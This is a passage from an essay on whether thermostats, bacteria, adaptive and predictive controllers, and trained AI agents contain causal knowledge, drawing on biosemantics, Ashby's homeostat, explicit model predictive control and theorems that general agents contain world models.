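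A normal cell can reverse its response to temperature, but it does so by a fixed rule with two inputs, temperature and the level of attractants. *Mechanism of bidirectional thermotaxis in Escherichia coli* (2017) confirmed that the bacterium normally favours warmth but favours cold after it has adapted to high levels of two attractants. At intermediate levels it ignores temperature. The attractants alone switch the response, whether or not the cell has moved towards warmth and fared badly.

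### Whether natural selection knows anything

A population of bacteria can reverse its response to an attractant even when no single cell can. Suppose the attractant comes to mark poison instead of food, and one cell in a billion has an inverted receptor. If inverted cells leave 10 percent more descendants per generation than the others, they will make up half the population after about 220 generations, or nine days at one generation an hour. Such mutants may arise easily, since two extra amino acids are enough to invert the receptor.

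The population and selection together thus resemble the thermostat and its designer. One could describe selection as a series of trials, one per generation, that provide evidence stored in the proportions of different receptors. Those proportions do come to depend on what the attractant leads to.

But a designer can use a fact about heaters before building anything, and can reuse it to choose a fuse or estimate a bill. Selection changes the population only after many cells have lived or died under the old rule. It has no explicit knowledge by the standard set earlier, because it has no separate record that an attractant leads to food from which to infer anything else.

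Selection also favours responses that only loosely match what is good for the cell. *Negative Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* (Tso and Adler, 1974) surveyed which chemicals repel the bacterium. Most of the repellents were harmful, but some were harmless, and some harmful chemicals did not repel it. *E. coli* also swims towards MeAsp, which it cannot digest, because the chemical resembles the amino acid aspartate. An engineer with a list of poisons and nutrients would presumably have avoided some of these errors.

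The bacterium therefore has built-in knowledge, though neither the cell nor the process that shaped it has explicit knowledge. This weakens the idea that a controller's knowledge must really belong to its designer. A thermostat's knowledge may belong to its designer, but the bacterium came to fit its surroundings without anyone having understood why it does.

### Selection as a source of content

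In the philosopher Ruth Millikan's view, evolution has a different role. Selection need not involve any knowledge for its products to represent things. An internal signal represents whatever condition had to hold for the parts that used it to succeed in the way that explains why evolution preserved them.

Millikan's 1989 paper "Biosemantics" discusses bacteria that contain tiny magnets, an example Dretske had used earlier. In the northern hemisphere, the Earth's magnetic field slopes downwards, so the magnets point these cells towards deeper water, away from oxygen that would kill them. If someone moves the bacteria to the southern hemisphere, where the field slopes upwards, they swim up into the oxygen and die. Millikan says that the magnet represents the direction of oxygen-free water, because that is what the rest of the cell needs it to match. On her view, the transplanted cell has a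 false representation, whereas it would still be accurate if the magnet represented magnetic north.

Her theory suggests that a drop in receptor activity in *E. coli* represents an increase in nutrients. Cells that swim towards MeAsp are then making a mistake, even though their receptors are detecting what they always detect. Being able to count this as a mistake is an advantage over theories on which a signal represents whatever causes it. Her theory also gives the bacterium a standard of success that, unlike a thermostat's, does not depend on an owner's wishes.

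Virgo and colleagues are more cautious. They think a biologist who calls some of an organism's states good is using a fiction that stands in for knowledge of, or a hypothesis about, the organism's evolutionary history. But such a hypothesis can be wrong, so a biologist cannot call just any state good. Millikan's position seems stronger, though evolutionary history may not determine whether the signal is about nutrients, amino acids or better conditions in general.

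A more serious objection is that content of this kind has no effect on how the cell works. If chemists assembled an exact copy of *E. coli* from scratch, it would swim towards food just as well, but on Millikan's theory its signals would represent nothing, because it would have no history of selection. She accepts this consequence for accidental duplicates of people too. Her theory can explain what the signals are for, but the cell's present chemistry is enough to explain how it works. Kennaway made the same point about the thermostat.

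Even if Millikan is right, the signal's content is not causal knowledge. She thinks the simplest signals both describe a situation and direct a response, so the receptor's signal would mean something like "nutrients are increasing, keep going". The signal helped past cells partly because continuing in the same direction tends to bring more nutrients, but that fact is not part of what the signal represents about the present.

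### Ashby's homeostat

Selection needs many generations to reverse a response. In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who later co-authored the good regulator theorem, built the homeostat, an electrical machine that could reverse a response while it was running. He described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952).

The machine has four identical units. Each has a magnet on top that carries a needle and can swing to either side. The needle's position determines the current that the unit sends through coils in the other three, and this current pushes on their magnets. Each connection has a strength and a direction, which can make one needle follow another or move the opposite way. Some combinations of strengths and directions bring all the needles back to the centre after a disturbance, and others drive them to the ends of their range.

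The experimenter can set the connections by hand or leave some to a stepping switch of the kind used in telephone exchanges. Each unit has one such switch with 25 positions, so four switches allow 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the settings from a table of random numbers. While a unit's needle stays near the centre, its switch does not move. When the needle strays beyond set limits, the switch steps to a new position and keeps stepping at intervals until the needle stays within them. Ashby called a system that behaves like this "ultrastable".

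In one experiment, Ashby let two units affect each other. He set the first unit's effect on the second by hand, and a switch set the second's effect on the first. At first the pair was stable, and when he pushed the second unit's needle up, the first unit's needle also went up. He then reversed the connection he had set by hand. Both needles ran to their limits, and the switch stepped through its settings until one brought them back. When Ashby pushed the second needle up again, the first went down, because the switch had reversed the other connection, which compensated for his change.

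A simple model shows what the machine had to find. Let x and y be the positions of the needles:

dx/dt = −x + py

dy/dt = −y + qx

The experimenter sets q, and the switch sets p. Both needles return to the centre if pq is less than 1, and move away from it if pq is greater than 1. Suppose p = −1 and q = 2, so pq = −2 and the pair is stable. If the experimenter changes q to −2, pq becomes 2 and the pair is unstable. Any value of p above −0.5 would make it stable again. If the switch can set p to any of 25 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, 18 of them are above −0.5.

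Of those 18 settings, 12 reverse the original direction of p, one disconnects the units, and five keep the original direction but make p weaker. The switch stops at whichever of the 18 it reaches first. So when the machine settles, we can infer that its setting works, but not which way the experimenter's connection now runs.

The machine also keeps no record of earlier solutions, so it may have to search again if the experimenter restores the original connection. If he reverses the connection repeatedly, the switch will eventually stop at one of the 11 values of p between −0.5 and 0.5, which work in both directions. Ashby predicted this outcome too, and the machine produced it.

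Like natural selection, the homeostat tries variations at random and keeps what survives. Both become slow when many things have to be right at once. If each connection has an even chance of being in the right direction, and the machine tries a new combination every three seconds, four connections take about 48 seconds on average, but 20 take more than a month. The designer also has to choose suitable limits for the task and allow enough time between steps, because a switch that steps too quickly can move past a good setting before the needles have come back.

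### Control when the direction of the effect is unknown

Later work replaced the homeostat's random search with a smooth rule. Suppose a quantity x obeys

dx/dt = ax + bu

where u is the controller's action. If a is positive, x runs away from zero unless the controller acts. The number b says how strongly the action affects x, and its sign says in which direction. With b positive, a negative u reduces a positive x, but with b negative it makes x grow faster. The control theorist Stephen Morse asked whether a single smooth controller could bring x to zero without information about the sign of b.

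The mathematician Roger Nussbaum answered yes in "Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control" (1983). He also proved that no controller can do it if its equations use only sums, products and quotients of its variables. It needs a function that keeps changing sign, such as a cosine. The version that textbooks often give is

u = N(k)x, with dk/dt = x² and N(k) = k² cos k

The controller stores one number, k, which grows whenever x is not zero, and grows faster when x is large. As k grows, the multiplier N(k) swings between positive and negative, and each swing is larger than the last. The controller therefore pushes one way for a while, then the other, then the first way again with more force. When x reaches zero, k and the multiplier stop changing.

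The table shows two cases, both with a = 1, x starting at 1 and k starting at 0. In the first, b is 1, so the controller needs a negative multiplier. In the second, b is −1, so it needs a positive one.

| k | Multiplier N(k) | x if b = 1 | x if b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −1.7 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | −5.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 2.80 | −7.4 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | −10.5 | | 6.4 |
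| 5 | 7.1 | | 7.0 |
| 6 | 34.6 | | 3.0 |
| 6.13 | 37.1 | | 0 |

If b is 1, the first push goes the wrong way and x more than doubles. The multiplier then turns negative and x falls to zero. If b is −1, the first push goes the right way but is too weak to stop x from growing. The second goes the wrong way and drives x much further from zero, and the third is strong enough to bring it back. In both cases x is close to zero within one and a half units of time.

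One can prove that the rule always succeeds for such a system. The rate of change of x² is 2(a + bN(k))x², and since x² is also the rate of change of k, x² depends on k alone:

x² = x₀² + 2ak + 2b(k² sin k + 2k cos k − 2 sin k)

Here x₀ is the starting value of x. As k grows, the term 2bk² sin k swings further above and below zero and eventually outweighs the other terms, whatever the sign of b. If k kept growing, the right-hand side would therefore become negative, which is impossible because it equals a square. So k must stop growing at or before the first value that makes the right-hand side zero, and it can stop only if x has gone to zero.

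This controller passes the reversed-heater test. Suppose it has settled at k = 2.80 with b = 1, and someone changes b to −1. After the next small disturbance, x grows to about 6 before k reaches 5.9, where the multiplier is positive and x returns to zero. But k can never decrease. If someone changes b back to 1, x grows to about 11, because this time the controller pushes harder in the wrong direction before reversing.

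### What the final setting records

This controller revises its own multiplier after poor results, which counts in its favour under Ryle's standard for "knowing how". After a reversal, the integral room controller's running sum made the error worse, but this controller's multiplier ends at a value that works.

It is less clear whether k amounts to knowledge of the action's effect. When a is positive, x can settle only if the multiplier has the opposite sign to b. Someone who knows the rule, and that x would otherwise run away, can therefore infer from k which way the action pushes. The room controller's fixed multiplier carries no such information.

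But k stores the sum of past squared errors, which is a poor record of b. With b = 1, k stops at 2.80 if x starts at 1, and at 9.88 if x starts at 10. With b = −1 and x starting at 1, it stops between those values, at 6.13.

If x would return to zero without help, even the direction may be impossible to infer from k. Suppose a = −1 and x starts at 1. If b is 1, k stops at 0.55 and the multiplier at about 0.26. If b is −1, k stops at 0.47 and the multiplier is again positive. The controller's setting works in both cases, although in the first it pushes x the wrong way, because the push is too weak to keep x from returning to zero.

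A different kind of adaptive controller estimates b by comparing its actions with the changes that follow. The estimate could be accurate even if x settles by itself, and an engineer could use it for other purposes, such as calculating how large a push would move x by a given amount. Such an estimate is much closer to explicit knowledge, though both kinds of controller can pass the reversed-heater test.

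Nussbaum's rule also relies on several facts its designer had to supply. The action must have some effect, since no rule can help if b is zero, and that effect must stay in one direction long enough for the controller to settle. The controller must also have enough power. In the case with b = −1, the action briefly reaches about 140, although x started at 1. A real heater would reach its limit long before that, and x might then grow without limit.

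The rule also relies on x being able to settle at exactly zero. If noise keeps x about 0.1 away from zero, k continues to rise by about 0.01 per unit of time. A controller that had settled at 2.80 would then start pushing x the wrong way after about 190 units of time, although nothing about the plant had changed. Engineers can prevent this by making the controller ignore errors below a certain size, but they need to know how noisy the plant is to choose that size.

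## A predictive controller and the lookup table that replaces it

Two controllers can take the same action in every situation even though only one contains a model of the plant. Engineers deliberately build such pairs by designing a controller that predicts the results of its actions, computing all its decisions in advance, and installing only a table of those decisions. Comparing the two controllers shows the benefit of representing causal knowledge explicitly.

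### Controllers that predict

One of the oldest controllers with a built-in model is the Smith predictor, which Otto Smith invented in 1957 for systems that respond after a delay. Suppose heat reaches a room through pipes half an hour after the controller turns it on, a delay long enough to make a simple controller overshoot. The Smith predictor simulates the room without the delay, so the controller can immediately account for heat that is still on its way. A second, delayed copy of the simulation predicts what the thermometer should read now. The controller treats any difference between this prediction and the actual reading as the effect of a disturbance, and corrects for it.

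Kennaway, who denies that thermostats contain models, agrees that the Smith predictor contains one. But the predictor would still fail the reversed-heater test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermometer reading would fall below the prediction after half an hour. The controller would respond as if a window were open and increase its heating signal, which would make the room colder.

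Model predictive control, which chemical plants and oil refineries have used since the 1980s, relies more heavily on its model. At each step, the controller measures the state of the plant and predicts where different sequences of actions would lead over the next few steps, a span called the horizon. It picks the sequence that scores best on a formula the designer chose, among those that stay within limits such as the heater's maximum power. A program called a solver usually finds this sequence without trying every one. The controller then carries out only the first action, measures again, and repeats the calculation.

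### One step ahead

The smallest example has one number, x, which should be close to zero, and one action, u, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The controller's model says that the action simply adds to x:

next x = x + u

The controller predicts one step ahead and minimises (next x)² + u², which penalises both distance from zero and effort. The table gives the predicted next x and the resulting sum for five possible actions when x is 1. The last two columns show what the controller would calculate if its model had the opposite sign.

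| u | Next x if it is x + u | Cost | Next x if it is x − u | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

With the original model, −0.5 is the best of all possible actions, not just of these five. The cost (x + u)² + u² is lowest where its slope, 2(x + u) + 2u, is zero, which gives u = −x/2. When x is more than 2 away from zero, this formula gives an action larger than the limit allows, so the controller uses full power. Starting from 4, x goes to 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

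### Storing the answers

The best action depends only on x, so a computer can work it out for every x beforehand:

| If x is | then u is |
|---|---|
| below −2 | 1 |
| from −2 to 2 | −x/2 |
| above 2 | −1 |

A controller that stores these three rules acts exactly like the predictive controller, but no part of it represents how u affects x. *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad and colleagues, 2002) presents a general method for calculating such tables. It applies to plants described by linear equations, with limits on their states and actions and with squared costs like the one above. The best rule is linear within each region of the table, and neighbouring rules give the same action where their regions meet. To act, the controller only has to find the region that contains the current state and apply its rule.

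Engineers call this *explicit* model predictive control because the table spells out the control rule in full, and they call the version that solves the problem at every step *implicit*. The names would be reversed if they described causal knowledge, since only the "implicit" controller has an explicit model. Kennaway's critics said that a thermostat uses the stored result of its designer's reasoning, and that is literally true of this table.

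*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) makes a similar distinction between two systems for repairing appliances. One has the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, check the plug", and the other has the belief that an unplugged appliance won't start. The first can act at once, but the second has to work out what to do, so it is slower and makes different kinds of mistakes. Cummins accepts that a system with the rule in its memory knows what to do, but denies that this means it knows what the other system knows. He also distinguishes storing a rule from merely executing it. A circuit that halved x, reversed its sign and cut the result off at 1 would execute all three rules in the table without storing any of them.

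The table contains less information than the model that produced it. If the action is only half as strong, so that next x = x + 0.5u, the same calculation gives u = −0.4x, up to the limit. If the action is instead twice as strong as in the original, so that next x = x + 2u, the best rule is again u = −0.4x. Both cases call for little effort, because the weak action achieves too little to justify more and the strong one doesn't need more. An engineer who found this table and knew which cost it minimised still could not tell which of the two plants it was for. The engineer could tell from the model, because when x is 1 and u is −0.4, it predicts a next x of 0.8 for the weak action and 0.2 for the strong one.

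### Reversing the action

Now suppose that the action's effect is reversed, so that the next x is x − u. When x is 1, both controllers still choose −0.5, and x moves to 1.5. It then moves to 2.25, and after that one unit further from zero at every step. A predictive controller with a fixed model therefore fails the reversed-heater test in the same way as the table.

The predictive controller is easier to repair. An engineer can change one plus sign in its model to a minus sign, and the controller will then choose the right action for every x. All three rules in the table are wrong, but the engineer could keep them and reverse the table's output, because the limits on u are the same in both directions in this example. If u could only range from −1 to 0.5, the reversed table would use only half the available power when x was far below zero.

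A controller can also check a model's predictions. When x is 1 and u is −0.5, the model predicts 0.5, but x actually moves to 1.5. Dividing the change in x by the action gives 0.5/(−0.5) = −1, the action's true effect per unit. The next table compares the stored rules with a predictive controller that corrects its model this way after the first step.

| Step | x with stored rules | x with corrected model |
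|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.19 |

This quick correction assumes that nothing else affects x. A disturbance that added 1 would also have moved x to 1.5, and the Smith predictor always corrects as if a disturbance caused the error. Another step with the old rule would distinguish a disturbance from a reversed action. With a steady disturbance of 1, x would go from 1.5 to 1.75, but with a reversed action it would go to 2.25. So a wrong prediction shows that the model no longer fits, but finding out why may take further trials.

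Cummins thinks a representation counts as knowledge or belief only if the system can use it as a premise in reasoning and can evaluate it against evidence. A fixed predictive model seems to meet the first condition in a limited way, because the controller calculates its actions from the model, but it doesn't meet the second. If the controller also uses its errors to correct the model, the model comes much closer to meeting both.

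### A new goal

Suppose the owner now wants x to be near 3 instead of 0. In the predictive controller, the engineer changes the cost to (next x − 3)² + u² and leaves the model unchanged. The best action becomes u = (3 − x)/2, up to the limit. The old table would keep driving x to 0.

Designers can prepare a table for some changes of goal. *Explicit Distributed MPC* (2026) points out that designers can treat a varying set point as another input to the table, alongside the state of the plant. The table covers every set point in the range they chose, but not a different kind of goal, such as reaching 3 as fast as possible regardless of the effort.

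Preparing the table for changes in the action's effect is harder. If b is the effect per unit of action, the best rule within the limits is u = −bx/(1 + b²). This is not linear in b, so b can't simply become another input to a table of linear rules. The designer could store one table for b = 1 and another for b = −1, with a switch that records which applies. The switch would be a distinct part that represents a causal fact, and the controller or an engineer could read and change it. Even a controller that only looks things up can therefore hold some causal knowledge fairly explicitly. This switch would have just one use, while a model of the action's effect has many, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives this kind of reuse as a reason for AI agents to learn models of the world.

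### Explicitness as a matter of degree

One might object that the two controllers differ only in how much work it takes to get information out of them. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, proposed roughly this measure of explicitness, in which a representation encodes information more explicitly the less computation a given system needs to extract it. For example, "5" encodes the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125" does. The measure depends on the system, since one that had memorised the powers of five could look up the root immediately.

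By this measure, neither controller is more explicit overall. The table is more explicit about the right action, which the predictive controller has to solve a problem to find. But the predictive controller's model is more explicit about the action's effect, which someone with only the table would have to work out by reasoning backwards from the rules and the goal.

Some lookup tables still contain parts of the model they were calculated from. *Towards Fewer Control Laws via Continuous-Time Multiparametric Programming* (Lamakani and Pistikopoulos, 2026) calculates control rules for a distillation column in two ways. Dividing one minute into ten steps gives rules made of plain numbers. In one region, for example, the last action is 2.654 times one error in composition plus 6.5 times another, plus a small constant. Treating time as continuous gives formulas that still include the matrices describing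 how the column behaves and how the control action affects it. An engineer could read the effect of the action directly from such a formula, but not from the plain numbers.

Kirsh also distinguished a structural view of explicitness, based on what a system stores, from a process view, based on how the system uses it. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) combines the two by requiring a certain structure while treating explicitness as a matter of degree. Steiner criticises both the classical and procedural accounts of explicit representation.

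The example with u = −0.4x suggests that a model and a table differ in more than how much computation it takes to access a fact. The table no longer contains the information about whether the action is weak or strong, so no amount of computation on it can recover that information. Kirsh's measure is useful for comparing how accessible a fact is in two systems, but we first have to check that both contain it.

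### Speed, memory and robustness

Engineers usually choose between the two controllers for practical reasons. A solver may need more calculations from some starting points than from others, so it can miss the deadline for the next action. *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (2025), which is about treating type 1 diabetes, adds that this variation makes battery life uncertain. A table's lookup time has a fixed limit, but the table often needs too much memory for a small device.

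According to Mihai, Stoican and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates*, the computation needed to build a table grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the plant and with the length of the horizon. But there are often far fewer regions than this growth might suggest. In the ten-step distillation example, each action can be at its upper limit, its lower limit or in between, which allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Lamakani and Pistikopoulos found that they needed only 23 regions, and just 5 when they treated time as continuous.

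Silva and Silvestre (2026) simulate a harder problem in *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances*. A spacecraft starts 1.4 to 2 kilometres behind its target and has about 50 minutes to get within 20 metres of the docking point. To save memory, the controller plans only its next two thrusts and assumes no others follow. The journey time is fixed, so a horizon with more steps has shorter steps.

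| Steps in the horizon | Regions | Memory (MB) | Time to build the table (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2,356 | 0.19 | 46 |
| 11 | 11,854 | 0.95 | 63 |
| 16 | 22,972 | 1.85 | 89 |
| 51 | 131,131 | 10.5 | 707 |

Even the largest table would fit on the flight computer of a very small satellite. One lookup took less than 300 nanoseconds on a workstation, and Silva and Silvestre estimate that it would take at most tens of microseconds on the satellite's much slower processor. The controller acts only once every 61 seconds, so a solver might well be fast enough too. The table's main advantages here are probably that its lookup time is predictable and that it removes the risk of a solver failing in flight.

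Solvers can also run on very small computers. *NMPCM* (2025) describes predictive control on small quadrotor drones with a 600 MHz microcontroller and at most 512 kilobytes of memory used. With the settings tested, the solver failed at horizons longer than 18 steps.

Replacing a solver with a table doesn't change a controller's robustness, as long as the table is exact and the plant stays within the range the table covers. In the one-line example, a steady disturbance that adds 0.3 to x at each step makes both controllers settle at x = 0.6 instead of 0. This is the same kind of steady error as in the proportionally heated room, and an integrator can remove it. The stored controller for a heat exchanger in *Self-tunable approximated explicit MPC* (2024) includes an integrator. Engineers also often make the controller calculate changes in its action instead of the action itself, but according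 to the same paper, this adds inputs to the table and makes it more complex.

A fixed table has the advantage that engineers can check it thoroughly before use. For the 11-step table, Silva and Silvestre proved that the spacecraft would stay within its limits and approach the docking point from every starting state in a specified range, which a hundred successful simulations could not have proved. After four steps, a single linear rule is enough for the rest of the journey. Their proof also covers disturbances up to five times as large as the ones they calculated, though the single rule then takes over after six steps.

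But the proof depends on the model used to build the table. If one thruster pushed the wrong way, the errors could easily exceed the disturbances the proof allows. Engineers on the ground could correct one column of numbers in the model and build a new 51-step table in about 12 minutes, because they still have the causal knowledge the spacecraft lacks. A spacecraft that corrected its own model in flight could respond sooner, but the original proof would no longer cover its behavior.

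When even listing the rules would take too long, engineers can train a substitute. *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* (2024) approximates a predictive controller by learning from recorded examples of its behaviour. The learner can be trained without being given the model or the full table, so good performance alone would not show whether it had come to contain the model, the table or neither.

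## Trained AI agents: when competence requires a model

An AI agent that engineers train rather than program may or may not contain a model, just like a network trained to imitate a predictive controller. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards, and a training program adjusts the agent's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that rewarded actions become more likely. Nobody has to write down what the actions do, but since 2024 several researchers have proved that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks must contain enough information about cause and effect for an outsider to reconstruct a model from its choices.

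### Frozen weights and changing behaviour

Kenton and colleagues trace much of a trained policy's goal-directedness to the process that created it, as they do with the thermostat, because the policy generally does not adapt once its weights are fixed. A network with memory can be an exception, because its behaviour can change during a run in response to what has happened so far, even though its weights do not change.

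Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* with a small simulated world called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent must reach the end of one arm, and it sees its position and which arm is the target. In the normal version, the "up" action moves it up and the "down" action moves it down. In the swapped version, they do the opposite. Nobody tells the agent which version it is in, and nothing in the corridor reveals it. The table gives the average success rates of six kinds of agent, with eight copies of each trained for 5,000 episodes.

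| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 |
| Sees a short window of recent positions and actions | 0.88 |
| Recurrent memory of positions | 0.75 |
| Recurrent memory of positions and actions | 0.78 |
| No memory, but told the version | 1.00 |
| Recurrent memory, and told the version | 0.78 |

An agent that picked an arm at random would succeed half the time. The agent without memory did worse because the same view of the fork called for opposite actions in the two versions, so its training never settled on either. It often dithered there until time ran out. The recurrent agents, whose networks carry information forward from step to step, did much better but still sometimes failed. They probably had some difficulty besides working out the version, since the recurrent agent that was told the version failed about as often.

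This closely resembles a reversed-heater test within a single run. A successful agent tries "up", finds that it has moved down, turns back and uses the other action. Like the integral controller, the agent changes its action while keeping the same full rule for turning past experience into action, but unlike the controller, it makes the right change.

Much of this ability to adapt still comes from training. The agents had practised in both versions, so they only had to recognise which of the two they were in. Their training would not have prepared them for a version in which "up" moved them sideways. Kenton and colleagues are therefore right about where the ability to adapt comes from, but an agent with frozen weights can still have it.

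### Coping with changes to the environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it copes with many changes to its environment. Their agent makes one decision in an environment where some variables affect others. An experimenter fixes or alters some of the variables, perhaps choosing at random between several such changes, and tells the agent about the change. The agent's regret is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible. If its regret is zero after every such change, an observer can work out from its decisions alone how all the variables that affect the score influence one another, and with what probabilities, except in environments where the probabilities and scores are very finely balanced.

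For example, suppose an agent forecasts whether a room will be warm or cold and scores 1 if it is right. If someone forces the heater on, the room becomes warm with probability 0.8, but the observer does not know this number. The observer tells the agent that someone will force the heater on with probability q and otherwise make the room cold. The chance of a warm room is then 0.8q. As the observer raises q, the best forecast changes from "cold" to "warm" when 0.8q passes 0.5, at q = 0.625. The observer sees the forecast change at this value and calculates the unknown probability as 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

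The answers to similar questions about a heater forced off might give a probability of 0.1, and the observer can then conclude that the heater warms the room. A forecaster who knew only how often heating and warmth occur together could not reliably answer these questions, because a good thermostat hides the heater's effect, just as cruise control hides the throttle's.

Real agents have some regret. If this forecaster's regret can be as high as 0.05, its forecast might change at any q between 0.594 and 0.656, so the observer's estimate could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small regrets, the error grows in proportion to the regret, and that the observer may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

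The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains why one might expect such a result. To control an outcome despite interference, an agent has to account for whatever directly affects the outcome, then whatever affects those things, and so on back through the environment. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To judge their risks without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

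The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every variable in the environment. It also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as forecasts and diagnoses, so it excludes every controller in a feedback loop. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a similar result for agents whose actions change their environment.

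### Pursuing many goals

An agent can also show knowledge by pursuing new goals in an environment that stays the same. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers environments with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

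Suppose that turning on a heater in a cool room warms the room within a minute with probability 0.7. An observer can find this number by giving the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. The agent can press button A and then succeed at most k times in ten tries with the heater, or press button B and then succeed more than k times in ten tries. In both cases, it returns to a cool room before each try. The observer only needs to see which button the agent presses.

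Option A has a 35 percent chance of working with k = 6 and a 62 percent chance with k = 7, so a perfect agent switches from B to A at k = 7. The observer subtracts a half from 7 and divides by the 10 tries to get an estimate of 0.65. With 100 tries, the switch comes at k = 70 and the estimate is 0.695. If the device were a cooler and the room warmed up only one time in ten, the switch over 100 tries would come at k = 10.

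Richens and colleagues prove that for an agent that handles all goals up to depth n, the error in the estimate P̂ of a probability P is limited by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A goal with 100 tries has a depth of 201, because each try counts as two steps and the button as one. If δ is 0.1, the error in the heater's probability is then at most about 0.05. With ten tries, it could be 0.15. Even agents that usually fail must encode accurate models if their failure rate stays the same on long enough goals. With δ = 0.9, the maximum error is again about 0.05 at a depth of about 1,800.

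An agent doesn't need to know about rare events, though. At depth 201, with δ = 0.1, the estimate for a 1-in-1,000 outcome could be off by 3 in 1,000, so the agent might treat that outcome as impossible.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of this procedure, which asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the heater, ten successes in a row are slightly more likely than three failures (2.8 against 2.7 percent), but eleven are less likely (2.0 percent). An agent that switches from successes to failures when the run of successes grows from ten to eleven reveals that the heater's probability of success is between 0.698 and 0.712.

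The test environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with random probabilities. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The table gives the average error in the extracted probabilities.

| Maximum depth setting | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
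| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply, but the procedure still worked quite well. Richens and colleagues had built these agents with explicit models. Each agent estimated the probabilities from its experience and planned with them, and the extraction program received only the resulting choices. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the procedure can recover a model, but it provides no evidence that agents trained without a model acquire one. Beyond a certain length, longer goals stop helping, probably because the procedure is by then recovering the agent's own estimates, which limited experience has made inaccurate.

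### Why a thermostat escapes both theorems

Neither theorem applies to a thermostat. It fails the reversed-heater test, so it lacks the low regret that Richens and Everitt assume. The later theorem requires an agent that can pursue many goals, but a thermostat has only one. Its dial changes the target temperature but can't set up a choice between six warmings and seven.

The thermostat's goal is also short-range. It may keep a house warm for years, but only by repeatedly choosing the setting that will move the temperature in the right direction now. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from perfect performance on immediate goals. Suppose a device has to make a room warm within the next minute and always turns the heater on. That is the best choice if the heater works 90 percent of the time and the room otherwise warms up 20 percent of the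 time. It is still the best choice if the heater works only 30 percent of the time, and no other choice is better even if the heater has no effect. The observer therefore cannot rule out any value for the probability that the heater works.

A device with one short-range goal may still contain a model, as the one-step predictive controller did, but success at that goal is not evidence that the device contains a model.

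One theorem concerns changes in how the environment works, such as a reversed action, and the other concerns new goals. These are the same two kinds of change that separated the predictive controller from its table. An agent can handle new goals without being able to handle changes in the environment. For example, if someone swaps the heater for a cooler after training, an agent that encodes an accurate model of the old room may keep acting on that model.

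Richens and colleagues add that coping with an environment that has changed requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing goals in one that has not. Suppose an electric heater glows whenever it gives off heat. An agent that knows what usually follows each of its actions can pursue any goal involving the glow and the warmth without knowing whether the glow causes the warmth. But if somebody covers the element with something that hides the light, the agent will need to know whether the warmth depends on the glow.

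### Random choices and incomplete information

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. An agent that chooses at random still reveals the probabilities if its failure rate is below one half. Above that, it could choose between the two buttons by tossing a coin and reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker, with the limit on the error rising from about 0.05 to 0.07 for the heater with 100 tries and δ = 0.1. For agents that do not randomise, Cifuentes also shows that it is enough to use choices between just two sequences, like the runs of successes and failures in the experiment.

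Surprisingly, an observer can recover the probabilities from an agent's choices even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The agent needs knowledge only for its first choice, when it must press the right button. It can then act at random, since it will eventually complete the required tries and there is no penalty for delay. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if time mattered, or if the goals referred only to things the agent could observe. We therefore learn rather little from it about how an agent acts in a world it can only partly observe.

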